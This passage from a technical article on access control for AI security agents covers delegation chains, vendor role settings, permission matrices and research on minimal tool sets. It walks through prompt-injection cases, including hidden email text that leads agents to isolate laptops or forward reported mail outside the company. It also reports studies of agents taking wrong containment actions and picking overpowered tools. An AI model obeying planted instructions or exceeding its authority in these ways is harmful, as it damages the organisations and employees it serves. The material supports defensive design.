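At three in the morning an alert starts the agent, and there is no user whose permissions the software can look up. If it treats the missing user as someone with no permissions, the intersection is empty and the agent can do nothing until Ana arrives. A team that wants overnight cover has to drop the term:

effective permissions = agent's permissions ∩ operator policy ∩ task scope

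The agent can now isolate devices, although it could not do so for Ana that afternoon. The company may well want this, since an attacker with a stolen password may act outside office hours. The agent's authority comes from the administrator who assigned the role, and the agent's owner is responsible for the result.

However, anyone who can trigger such a run can make use of its permissions. In the phishing example, an employee's report raises the alert, so an attacker may only need to send an email that somebody reports at night. Ana could get around her own limits by scheduling a task for after her shift. The company can prevent this by keeping her permissions in the formula for any run she schedules. For runs started by an alert, it can write a stricter operator policy, such as one that lets the agent isolate ordinary laptops but not servers.

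Ana's permissions are technically difficult to keep in force while she is asleep, because she can't approve a new token. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Paul Carlton proposed a way for software to keep its access to a user's data when the user is unreachable. Participants questioned whether the work belonged in the group hearing the proposal or in the one that maintains OAuth, and suggested several existing mechanisms that might already cover it.

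### Identity settings in three products

Customers choose which identity an agent uses in Microsoft's Security Copilot, the product family that includes its phishing agent. According to Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*, the person who sets up a Microsoft-built agent either creates a new agent identity, which Microsoft recommends, or assigns an existing user account. Microsoft notes that if the agent inherits the account of the person setting it up, that account determines which data the agent can reach.

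Agents from Microsoft's partners need an extra approval if they use a Microsoft tool and read data from a product such as Defender or Sentinel. A Global Administrator, one of the most powerful roles in a Microsoft system, must first approve the permissions the agent requests. A less senior colleague can then finish the setup, which includes choosing an existing user account for the agent and signing in with it.

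Palo Alto Networks builds the user's limit into its Cortex XSIAM platform. According to its *Agentic Assistant role-based access control*, a person who lacks permission to isolate a device, such as Ana, cannot use an agent to isolate one. Ben may disable accounts himself, so his permissions alone would not stop an agent from disabling one. To prevent that, the company needs a limit on the agent as well.

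ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, applies both limits through a feature called role masking. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) describes two ways to run an agent. As a "dynamic user", the agent receives only the invoking person's roles that also appear on the agent's permitted list. As an "AI user", it runs under a predefined identity with all of that identity's roles, and masking does not apply. A separate access control list determines who may invoke the agent. ServiceNow warns that customers often mistake this list for a limit on what the agent does.

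Role masking intersects roles, not individual permissions, and the results can differ. Write perm(R) for all the permissions that a set of roles R provides. Then:

perm(user's roles ∩ permitted roles) ⊆ perm(user's roles) ∩ perm(permitted roles)

Ana holds the Analyst role, and the agent has its own role. The two roles share three permissions, but a mask that listed only the agent's role would leave Ana with none, because she doesn't hold that role. Adding Analyst to the mask would restore the three permissions but also let the agent classify alerts. It is better to split the roles into a Reader role with the three read permissions and separate roles for classifying, isolating and disabling. A mask of Reader and Isolator then gives Ana three permissions and Ben four, as in the table.

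### Delegation through several agents

In larger systems, an agent called the orchestrator receives the request, plans the steps and hands some of them to sub-agents. Surapani and colleagues rank the parties involved in a principal hierarchy, where a principal is any party whose authority matters to the decision. The human user is at the top, followed by the operator, the orchestrator, the sub-agents and finally the tools. This order describes authority, not the path that data takes. For example, an agent needs permission to read a mailbox, which is at the bottom of the hierarchy, but the mailbox's contents flow back up and can influence every agent above it.

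Authority should only shrink on the way down. Let S₀ be the scope that Ana's request starts with, and let Pᵢ be the permissions of the agent at hop i. Each hop then gives:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ∩ Pᵢ, so that S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ and so on

A sub-agent that summarises emails should not inherit the right to delete them, even if the orchestrator has it.

OAuth Token Exchange is one way to do this. The orchestrator has a token that names Ana and allows it to read mail and query sign-in logs. For the step that involves only mail, the system presents this token to the authorisation server and requests another. The server issues a token with Ana still in `sub`, the mail sub-agent in `client_id` and only `mail.read` in the scope. The exchange narrows access only if the server's policy refuses requests for broader access. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) proposes rules for using the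 exchange this way without adding new fields to the token.

Tools should exchange tokens too, rather than forward the agent's token to the services behind them. Kasselman and colleagues call forwarding an anti-pattern because anyone who steals the token can use it elsewhere. For calls among the small programs that make up a service, they recommend a transaction token, which covers one operation with fixed details. An attacker who found the transaction token for isolating laptop LT-2231 in a log file could not use it to isolate any other laptop.

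All of this fails if one agent in the chain has a stronger credential and uses it. Suppose the team's orchestrator has a mail sub-agent and a response sub-agent:

1. Ana asks who else received the phishing email. Through the orchestrator she can read alerts, read reported mail and query sign-in logs.
2. The orchestrator obtains a token for the mail sub-agent that allows it only to read mail.
3. The mail sub-agent reads the phishing email, which contains a hidden warning that the security team's laptops are infected. The warning ends up in the sub-agent's summary.
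4. The orchestrator reads the summary and asks the response sub-agent to isolate the laptops.
5. The response sub-agent signs in to the device management system with its own credential. That credential permits isolation because the team also uses this sub-agent overnight.
6. The device management system finds that the response sub-agent may isolate devices, and it disconnects the laptops.

Neither Ana nor the mail sub-agent had permission to isolate anything. The response sub-agent's scope should have been empty, because the orchestrator's three read permissions did not overlap with the sub-agent's own permission to isolate. Instead, the sub-agent's own permissions replaced the inherited scope at step 5. Surapani and colleagues describe the same failure in an agent that summarises invoices. The agent passes an instruction from an email to a finance sub-agent but drops the read-only limit,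 and the final service cannot detect that an outsider's text prompted the request.

The device management system could have refused the call if it had required a token naming Ana for any run she started. Microsoft similarly recommends that systems at the end of the chain check roles and scope on every call rather than assume the orchestrator has done so. The team could also give the response sub-agent a separate identity for overnight work, so that daytime runs can't use the stronger credential.

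ServiceNow customers can create the same gap through configuration. The platform checks a workflow, then the agent within it, then the tool, and at each stage it can mask roles that remain from the previous one. If the workflow runs as a dynamic user, it may narrow Ana's roles to Reader. But if the agent in that workflow runs as an AI user, the agent gets all of the AI user's roles, and the tool checks its access list against those.

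A different problem arises when sub-agents use the orchestrator's credentials, because every request then looks like the orchestrator's. Karthik Rampalli described this problem at the July IETF meeting. Rampalli's proposal, PEDIGREE, would record the delegation at each hop. Other participants replied that existing safeguards can prevent credential sharing, for example by tying a credential to a cryptographic key that its holder must prove it has.

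### Standards for agent identity in late 2026

Most of the pieces for a chain like Ana's already exist, but the standards bodies are still working out how to combine them. NIST began its effort in February 2026 with the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's notice for a November conference session.

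NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence plans a project to demonstrate identity and authorization technology for software and AI agents. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The centre has not yet produced a draft project description and still invites comments. It now writes "SI agents", for "Super Intelligence", which makes the project harder to find under its old name.

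The IETF has moved further. Kasselman and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, wrote a draft that shows how to combine existing protocols rather than proposing a new one. At the July meeting most of those who spoke supported the draft, though one participant objected that it conflated definitions. The IETF's working group on workload identity, which covers accounts for running software, has since adopted the draft, and by September the group's own version had replaced it. That version is still a work in progress, and following it is voluntary for companies.

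Many other proposals compete for the same engineers' attention. George Fletcher counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months and called the amount overwhelming, according to the minutes of the OAuth group's June meeting (IETF, 2026). Some proposals have already expired, including *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), which proposed a dedicated method for agents acting on behalf of users and expired in February 2026.

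Newer drafts deal with narrower problems. *Workload Authorization Grant*, by Carleton (2026) of Anthropic, adapts the framework of Kasselman and colleagues to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Delegation between companies is less settled. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing tokens suit a single organisation and a few hops. A separate July session considered a new working group on communication between agents. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* record support for forming the group but not for its proposed scope.

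Companies can already deploy MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which Model Context Protocol declared stable in mid-2026. It lets an employer decide centrally which MCP servers its staff may connect to. An employee signs in once, and the company's identity system then vouches for that person to each approved server's authorisation server, which issues an access token. According to the identity vendor Descope, the July version of MCP left authorisation mostly unchanged but included this extension in an official revision for the first time. The July version also requires clients to check which authorisation server a response came from. The Agentic AI Foundation says this blocks "mix-up" attacks, in which a client confuses a malicious authorisation server with an honest one.

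The extension covers only the connection and its scope. InfoQ (2026) reported that it does not inspect MCP traffic once the server has issued the token. Ana's employer could use it to stop her agent from connecting to the device management server. If the employer allows the connection, that server must still check whether Ana may isolate LT-2231.

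## Which permissions to restrict

Limiting the agent to permissions that both it and Ana hold only helps if the agent's own role is sensible. During an overnight run, no user's permissions narrow that role, so any mistake in it takes full effect. The administrator who writes the role also has many permissions to consider, since Cortex XSIAM has ten separate switches just for actions on laptops, servers and other endpoints, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Action Center permissions*.

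### Four tests for a permission

An administrator can rank permissions by asking four questions:

- Reversibility: can the team undo the action?
- Reach: how many systems or people can one call affect?
- Visibility: can the action stop defenders from seeing an attack?
- Escalation: can the action produce further permissions?

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to sort agent actions by impact and reversibility into three groups: those the agent takes alone, those it notifies people about, and those a person approves.

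Visibility and escalation deserve more weight, because failures there disable the other safeguards. A team can reverse a wrong action only if it notices it, and a limited role does little to restrict an agent that can give itself another one. Palo Alto Networks labels pausing a device's protection "high risk", the same label it gives to permanently deleting files. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a form of escalation called gatekeeping, in which an agent may have no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access. A review of the agent's data permissions would miss this.

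The table applies the tests to the main groups of permissions in security operations. The answers are judgements about a typical company.

| Permission group | Can the team undo it? | Reach of one call | Can it blind defenders? | Can it create permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read alerts and telemetry | Not once data has leaked | Up to the whole company | No | Only if logs contain passwords |
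| Read message content | Not once data has leaked | Every mailbox in scope | No | Sometimes, through reset links |
| Close alerts | Yes, if someone notices | One incident | Yes | No |
| Containment actions | Usually | One device to the whole company | Sometimes | No |
| Remote command sessions | Not always | One device | Yes | Yes, through stored logins |
| Change detection rules or exclusions | Yes, but not the missed alerts | Every matching event | Yes | No |
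| Delete logs | No | Every later investigation | Yes | No |
| Read stored secrets | Only by replacing the secret | Everything the secret opens | Indirectly | Yes |
| Administer accounts and roles | Partly | The whole company | Yes | Yes |

Containment actions differ in how easily a responder can undo them. When XSIAM isolates a laptop, it cuts off all the laptop's network access except its connection to the platform, so a responder can reconnect it remotely. A responder can also restore a quarantined file, but not a destroyed one. The number of people affected also matters, even when an action is reversible, because reversing it does not recover the time they lost. Isolating a laptop for an hour interrupts one person's work, while isolating the mail server for an hour stops everyone's mail.

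The agent's own judgement is a poor substitute for these limits. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes experiments in which agents took irreversible actions that affected users, without recognising that they had gone beyond their competence.

### Permissions that look minor

Closing an alert changes one field in a database, and anyone on the team can reopen it with a click. But if the agent mistakes the phishing email for a newsletter and closes the alert, nobody has a reason to reopen it. Ana never sees the alert, and the attacker keeps the stolen account.

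Even good analysts dismiss some real attacks. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate incidents, experienced analysts detect roughly 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. An agent that matched them and could close alerts alone would therefore close the alerts for roughly 10–15% of real attacks.

A wrong exclusion does more damage than a wrong closure because it also hides future alerts. In XSIAM, an exclusion rule suppresses every issue that matches its conditions. If a contractor's network keeps causing false sign-in alarms and the agent excludes that network, an attacker who later signs in through it raises no alert. Palo Alto Networks' *Issue Exclusions permissions* recommends that the most junior analysts escalate false positives and have no access to exclusions.

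Feedback to an agent can work like an exclusion. Microsoft's triage agent stores an analyst's correction as a "lesson" and uses it as supporting evidence for later verdicts. A lesson has a weaker effect than a fixed rule, but the effect lasts. Anyone whose permissions at least equal the agent's can teach it, but only a Security Administrator can reject a lesson. A cautious team would review lessons the way it reviews exclusions.

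Reading a stored secret, such as a password or an API key, is in effect a grant of access. Let P(a) be the agent's permissions, K the secrets it can read and owner(k) the account that secret k opens. The agent can then reach:

reach(a) = P(a) ∪ ⋃ { P(owner(k)) : k ∈ K }

If one of those accounts can read more secrets, the set grows again. The agent in the phishing example has no permission to disable accounts, but if it can read a configuration file that contains the directory administrator's password, it can disable every account in the company while the role table still shows "No". If the team later removes the agent's access to the file, it also has to change the password, because the agent may have copied it.

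### A matrix for agents

The matrix below covers five roles that a team might give an agent. A triage agent sorts alerts, an investigation agent traces what an intruder did, and a response agent contains the attack. A detection engineering agent writes the rules that raise alerts, and an administration agent manages accounts and settings. "Approval" means that a person confirms each call before it runs. "Never" applies only to agents, and a person in the same job may well need the permission. A dagger marks a cell that rests at least partly on vendor or official guidance, and every other cell is a judgement from the four tests.

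| Permission group | Triage | Investigation | Response | Detection engineering | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read alerts and telemetry | Allowed† | Allowed† | Allowed† | Allowed† | Approval |
| Read message content | Allowed† | Approval | Never | Approval | Never |
| Close alerts | Approval | Approval | Never | Never | Never |
| Isolate one ordinary laptop | Never† | Never | Allowed | Never | Never |
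| Other containment, such as disabling an account | Never† | Never | Approval† | Never | Never |
| Remote command sessions | Never† | Approval† | Approval† | Never | Never |
| Change detection rules or exclusions | Never† | Never | Never | Approval† | Never |
| Delete logs | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never† |
| Read stored secrets | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Create accounts or change roles | Never | Never | Never | Never | Approval† |

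Most of the triage column follows Palo Alto's example roles for people. In those roles, junior analysts can see which devices are isolated but must escalate the decision to isolate one. They also cannot open remote command sessions. Palo Alto Networks' *Live Terminal permissions* cites the risks of accidental damage and evidence tampering as reasons, and both risks apply at least as strongly to an agent that reads email from attackers.

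The approval cells with daggers follow broader advice. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists the Australian Signals Directorate's July recommendations, which include human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. Microsoft recommends extra approval before an agent deletes data, exports it or changes privileges. The matrix is stricter about deleting logs and bans it, because an agent that has gone wrong could erase the record of what it did. The American government's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, supports that ban for administrators, saying that people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions.

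The most debatable "Allowed" entry in the matrix lets a response agent isolate an ordinary laptop on its own. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. Isolation scores well on all four tests when it affects one employee's laptop, but a company whose laptops run hospital equipment should decide differently.

Under the matrix, no agent may read stored secrets, although many tools need them. The software that executes a tool call can fetch the secret and use it without showing it to the model.

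### What Microsoft's triage agents require

The permissions that the Security Alert Triage Agent needs depend on which alerts the customer selects:

| Defender permission | Email alerts | Cloud alerts | Identity alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Copilot (read) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security data basics (read) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alerts (manage) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email & collaboration metadata (read) | Yes | No | No |
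| Email & collaboration content (read) | Yes | No | No |

A company that wants help only with cloud alerts can keep the agent out of its mail. Microsoft also limits each permission set to the matching data source, such as Defender for Office 365 for email. Consistent with the matrix, none of the sets includes Defender's Response permission or remote sessions.

Microsoft departs from this when closing alerts. Its agent closes false alarms by itself and passes only malicious cases to people. The agent therefore decides alone to close an alert, where a mistake can hide an intrusion, while mistakenly passing a case to a person would only waste time.

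Microsoft has a practical reason for this, since customers mainly want the product to remove false alarms from the queue. If Ana had to approve every closure, she would save little work and might start approving them without reading. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals. A team with thousands of reports could reasonably let the agent close low-severity alerts and have a person recheck a random sample. The team could also use that sample to estimate how many real attacks the agent was closing.

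The "Alerts (manage)" permission is also wider than its name implies. Microsoft gives it to the phishing agent so that the agent can classify alerts and track their state. According to Microsoft's list of Defender permissions, it also covers starting automated investigations, running scans, collecting investigation packages from devices and managing device tags. If a company's ABAC rule lets a response agent isolate anything tagged "laptop", anyone who can edit tags can change which machines that agent can isolate. An administrator cannot fix this by choosing a different role, because the smallest available permission includes all of these operations.

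Microsoft tells customers that the people who monitor the agent need permissions equal to or higher than the agent's. If the agent can read the content of reported mail, Ana must be able to read it too. Each permission a company gives the agent may therefore also have to go to the people who monitor it.

### How Cortex XSIAM divides permissions

Palo Alto Networks' example roles divide the work in more detail. Tier 1 analysts triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate and respond, and Tier 3 analysts handle complex cases. Threat hunters look for intruders who have not triggered an alert, and security engineers maintain the tools. Palo Alto Networks' *Role permissions by component* groups permissions by function, separating daily investigation and response from user administration and data collection. It advises customers to separate configuration from operations, though it accepts that roles overlap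 in smaller organisations.

The platform is less restrictive about reading data. A role can query every dataset unless an administrator turns on dataset limits. An agent with a copy of the Tier 1 role could not isolate a laptop but might be able to search all of the company's security data.

The senior roles combine duties that the matrix separates. A Tier 3 analyst can both destroy files on a device and create exclusions. Under Palo Alto Networks' *Detection Rules permissions*, even a Tier 2 analyst can edit detection rules, except those that block programs. The predefined role in the company's *Privileged Responder* can both write scripts and run high-risk ones on employees' devices, but cannot disable response actions or delete quarantined files. These combinations may suit an experienced person handling a few cases a day. An agent with the same role could write a faulty script and run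 it on many devices before anyone read it.

### Separation of duties between agents

RBAC handles such combinations of permissions through separation of duties, and both the static and dynamic forms work for agents. A static rule could prohibit any agent from both closing alerts and editing exclusions. A dynamic rule depends on what has happened in the current run or incident.

The phishing example needs one or the other. The agent's role combines reading reported mail, which the matrix gives to triage, with isolating laptops, which it gives to response. The company could split the role between two agents. It could also keep one agent and add a dynamic rule:

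`deny isolate_device if run.has_read_reported_mail and not call.approved_by_person`

The agent can still isolate a laptop after a suspicious sign-in, but it needs Ben's approval to do so once it has read text that an attacker may have written.

In *L3M* (2026), a research runtime for agents that extend themselves, an agent can grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. The runtime also supports having one agent build a program and another run it, so that neither can do both. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires two people to sign each policy and prevents agents from writing to policy storage.

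Two agents with different names may still not be two independent parties. If a second agent has to approve what the first proposes, a wrong action goes ahead only when both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong | first wrong)

Suppose hidden text in an email misleads each agent one time in five. If their errors are independent, both fail in 4% of cases. If both agents run the same model and read the same email, text that misleads one will usually mislead the other, so both could fail in close to 20% of cases. Running the second agent then costs money and adds a reassuring log entry, but improves safety very little.

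Shared memory has a similar effect, because a false lesson stored there reaches both agents. A shared operator also weakens the separation. If Ben configures both agents, he or an attacker with his password can make one propose an action and the other approve it. Sandhu and colleagues' warning about one person with two user identifiers applies here almost unchanged.

Approval can also pass between agents unintentionally. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes "trust transfer", in which one component's favourable audit makes a risky next step look legitimate. If an investigation agent writes that a laptop is "confirmed compromised", a response agent may treat the phrase as permission to act.

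A fixed program or a person makes a better second party than another copy of the model. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) put a fixed policy program between a planning agent and the component that carried out its actions, and added an independent auditor. With the full design, which also included an operating-system sandbox, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 7.7%. The sandbox accounted for a large part of the improvement, and Jing did not test agents that collude.

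### Two harmless permissions that are harmful together

Suppose an agent can read the suspicious mail that employees report, and an administrator also lets it send email because the security team wants it to thank those employees. The agent can now send confidential information from the reported mail to outsiders, which neither permission alone would allow.

If an agent can both read reported mail and send mail, an attacker can send a phishing email with hidden text that tells the agent to forward other reported messages to an outside address. Those messages may include invoices or personal details that employees reported by mistake. The mail server allows this because it checks the read and send permissions separately, and the agent has both. Neither check covers whether the outgoing message contains text from the reported mail.

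*Scan Before You Install* (2026) demonstrated such a case with an agent that had permission to read its conversation history and to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. An instruction planted in a software bug report re-entered the agent's context through the stored history. The two permissions did not establish that the user wanted the retrieved information sent to the recipient named in the instruction.

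In the phishing example, the administrator can prevent the harm by narrowing the second permission to a tool that only sends one fixed message to the employee who made the report, since the agent needs nothing more. Finding harmful pairs of permissions in advance is harder. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs, and many more chains of three or four. Whether a chain is harmful also depends on the task and the data that passes through it. RBAC can make two roles mutually exclusive, but only after someone has recognized that combining them is harmful.

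Palo Alto Networks' XSIAM can limit which cases a user may edit. Its documentation, *Cases and Issues permissions*, warns that a user who can edit one issue and run playbooks (automated sequences of response steps) may be able to change a larger case outside those limits.

Surapani and colleagues call a limit on combined use an "aggregation bound" and found it the least satisfied of their seven requirements for agent authorization. They rated ten families of mechanism on it. Eight, including role-based and attribute-based control, got "none", while information-flow control and provenance tokens got "partial". The ratings cover only the literature they reviewed. They explain that existing checks evaluate one call at a time, while enforcing an aggregation bound requires comparing everything the agent has read and done so far with what the task needed. Few systems record the task in a form that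 software can use for this comparison.

The gap is common in practice. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) scanned 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools and repeatedly reported problems that involved a chain of tools. One cause was that a tool could bypass a check on another tool on the same server.

Parisel offers a way to look for risky combinations before deployment. The method places a company's resources in a tree and scores any two actions on different resources, a and b, by how far apart they are:

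d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F is a weight from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. If the mail system and the device management system belong to different departments, D is 0, and with F at 1.5 the score is 0.75. If they belong to the same department, D is 1 and the score is about 0.19. The method links two agents if the largest relevant score reaches a threshold the company chooses and the agents can either communicate or one can write something the other reads. An administrator can follow the links to see which permissions an agent might influence through other agents.

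With a low enough threshold, this method would flag the orchestrator whose response agent isolated laptops because of a mail agent's summary. It would not flag the agent that reads and sends mail, because it only considers links between different agents, and it gives two actions on the same resource a score of zero. Parisel illustrates the method on a representative company, so we don't know how many false warnings it would give in a real one.

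Controls that work while the agent runs are more promising. *ChainCaps* (2026) describes a proxy that sits between agents and MCP servers and tracks how authority should shrink as data moves from tool to tool. On 82 tasks with five models, the proxy cut the attack success rate from 25–68% to at most 4.8%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless work. It is a prototype that a security team could not simply switch on in Defender or XSIAM.

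### What too little authority costs

Every "Never" in the matrix also has a drawback. Suppose the agent discovers at three in the morning that someone is using the stolen account from abroad. It is allowed to isolate the employee's laptop, but that wouldn't stop the attacker, who is using a different computer. Disabling the account would stop the attack, but only Ben can do that, so the attacker can read mail and try other systems until he wakes up.

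Restrictions also block ordinary work. Jing's design blocked six of 54 legitimate operations (11.1%). Those were general computing tasks, so the rate for incident response could be higher or lower.

The best argument for accepting these costs is how often agents contain the wrong thing. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, simulated an intrusion much like the phishing example. An attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to other machines, reaches data and tries to take it out. The defending agent has up to 15 steps in which it can read logs and emails, isolate machines, block domains or reset users. Some of what it reads contains planted instructions. Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each:

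| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Containment actions after checking trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often contained something harmless as well. They took a little over four wrong actions for every ten right ones, which is less alarming than the proportion of episodes with at least one wrong action. GPT-5.2 acted earliest and made mistakes in the most episodes. Sonnet 4.5 waited longest and made mistakes in the fewest, but it took no containment action in more than a third of its episodes.

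Companies can now deploy newer models than these, which may show more restraint. The simulation also cannot settle how much authority to give an agent. It counts steps rather than minutes, so it does not show how much further a real intruder would get while the team waited for a person. Barnes deducted points for wrong containment but not for failing to contain the attacker, reasoning that isolating the wrong server can take a business offline.

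*SIR-Bench*, by contrast, treats a missed attack as worse than a false alarm. Both choices make sense for their tasks. A false alarm in triage takes some of an analyst's time, while acting on one can shut down a working system. An agent should therefore raise alerts readily, close them cautiously, and be allowed to contain only what the team can easily restore.

By that standard, a company with nobody on duty at night has good reason to relax one cell of the matrix and let the response agent disable an ordinary employee's account until Ben reviews the case in the morning. The action is reversible, affects one person, hides nothing and creates no permissions. The company would still require approval to disable the accounts of administrators and the security team. It would also cap the number of accounts the agent can disable in a night, so that a malicious email could not make the agent lock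 out the whole staff.

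## Finding the smallest set of tools a role needs

Before withholding a dangerous permission, an administrator needs to know whether the agent can do its job without it. For employees, companies can use role mining, in which software looks for patterns in records of who holds which permissions. If forty analysts can all read alerts and query sign-in logs, the software proposes an Analyst role with those two permissions. A newly installed agent has no such record for the software to analyze.

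In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) test which tools an agent needs by taking tools away in a sandbox, a test environment they can reset, and checking whether the agent still completes the task. The team could instead give the agent every tool for a month and log its calls, but the log would only record which tools it used. The agent might call a tool every day when a safer one would do, or call an essential tool only once.

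### Removing tools to see what fails

PRISM defines a tool's necessity as the change in the chance of success when the tool is available. For a tool t, a task τ and a set S of other available tools:

N(t | τ, S) = P(success on τ with S and t) − P(success on τ with S alone)

Suppose the task is to find out which account the attacker controls, and the agent has three tools. With all three, it succeeds in 92% of runs. The numbers here are invented:

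| Tool removed | Success without it | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Query sign-in logs | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Read reported mail | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Isolate devices | 0.91 | 0.01 |

The agent needs the logs and does much better with the mail. With 50 runs per setting, the standard error of each difference near the bottom of the table would be about 0.06, so a necessity of 0.01 is indistinguishable from zero. A role for this task can leave out device isolation.

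Necessity also depends on the other tools in S. If each alert contains the full text of the email, the agent can manage without the mail tool by reading alerts, and without the alert tool by reading mail. Each tool then scores close to zero, but an administrator who removed both would leave the agent with nothing to read. PRISM therefore has to test combinations as well as single tools:

1. It runs each task with every tool available, for reference.
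2. It removes sets of tools, resets the sandbox and runs the task again. An agent with 47 tools has about 141 trillion possible subsets, so PRISM trains a model to predict the success of those it has not tried. It concentrates its experiments on small subsets, subsets with many high-risk tools, and subsets whose outcome the model cannot predict confidently.
3. It groups tasks with similar needs into roles. With too few roles, each one accumulates tools for unrelated tasks, and with too many, nobody can review them. PRISM stops near the point where another role brings little improvement.
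4. It trains a router to pick a role from the task's description, before the agent calls anything. If the router is unsure between two roles, the agent gets only the tools they share, and a user must confirm the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.
5. It trims each role against an attacker who has taken control through one tool, and offers the administrator several alternatives.

The last step uses a measure called the blast radius. Let H be all the high-risk tools, m the tools in the role, and Reach(e, m) the tools an attacker can get to from an entry tool e by feeding one tool's output into the next:

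blast radius = |Reach(e, m) ∩ H| / |H|

Among the roles that keep enough tasks working, PRISM looks for the one with the smallest blast radius at its worst entry point. When Luo and colleagues left this step out, the agents completed almost as many tasks, but the blast radius rose from 15.9% to 27.3%.

One of their cases shows why call records are a poor guide to which tools a role needs. An operations assistant had 47 tools and often had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It used a command terminal to search the logs in 31% of runs, so a method that selects tools by how often they are used would keep the terminal. Without the terminal, the assistant read a copy of the same logs in cloud storage and succeeded about as often. Its success rate fell from 93% to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files.

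### How well PRISM works

Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks. They compared it with other methods, including role mining from call records and Progent, for which they wrote permission policies by hand.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average tools available | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| Role mining | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
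| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

Role mining dropped necessary tools that agents seldom called and kept dangerous ones that they called often. PRISM also limited the damage from prompt injection. In 486 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, agents with every tool carried out at least one high-risk action 58.2% of the time, compared with 6.1% under PRISM. Most of the remaining failures came from tasks that needed permission to change something, so trimming the tool set further can't prevent them.

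The paper's main accuracy figure slightly overstates how well the method works. PRISM correctly predicted the effect of removing one or two tools 88.7% of the time, but only 81.4% when 20–40% of the tools remained. The lower figure is more relevant because PRISM's finished roles keep about 22% of the tools. A team should test a finished role on the team's own tasks before relying on it.

A security team should also repeat the test when it changes models. Luo and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a newer one may be able to complete a task without a tool that those models needed. Results were weakest on ToolEmu, where agents completed 71.3% of tasks with a blast radius of 23.6%. ToolEmu had the most tools of the benchmarks and the most ways to substitute one for another, and a security team's tools overlap in the same way.

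Removal tests can also expose tampering. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the instruction files that coding agents read, which an attacker can edit to request extra permissions. It removes one requested permission at a time and flags the file as suspicious if the agent's work still passes its tests.

### When there is more than one smallest set

A task can have two minimal sets of permissions, neither of which contains the other. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, looked for such cases in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Xu found them in 29.8–33.3% of tasks built from Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and 3.2% of those built from Google's.

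For example, an agent can read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services but lets the agent change BigQuery data. The other covers 565 operations in 27 services but is read-only. A company worried about sabotage should choose the read-only permission, and a company worried about leaks might choose the narrower one.

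Risk labels often don't distinguish between permissions that would each be sufficient for a task. Microsoft assigns its permissions a privilege level from 1 to 4. It gave both alternatives the same level in 67.4% of pairs in one of its two main access modes and 74.4% in the other. In one such pair, one permission reached 355 endpoints and the other reached 11. Models are unreliable at making this choice for an administrator. Xu gave six models a choice of sufficient permissions, and in 22.1% of decisions they picked one when another was at least as safe on all four of Xu's risk measures. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request.

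### Agents that choose the stronger tool

An unneeded tool would matter less if agents didn't use it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) used 544 simulated tasks to test whether agents do. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three that were more powerful, and any one of the six could complete it. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", but a second call worked.

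The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did it in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

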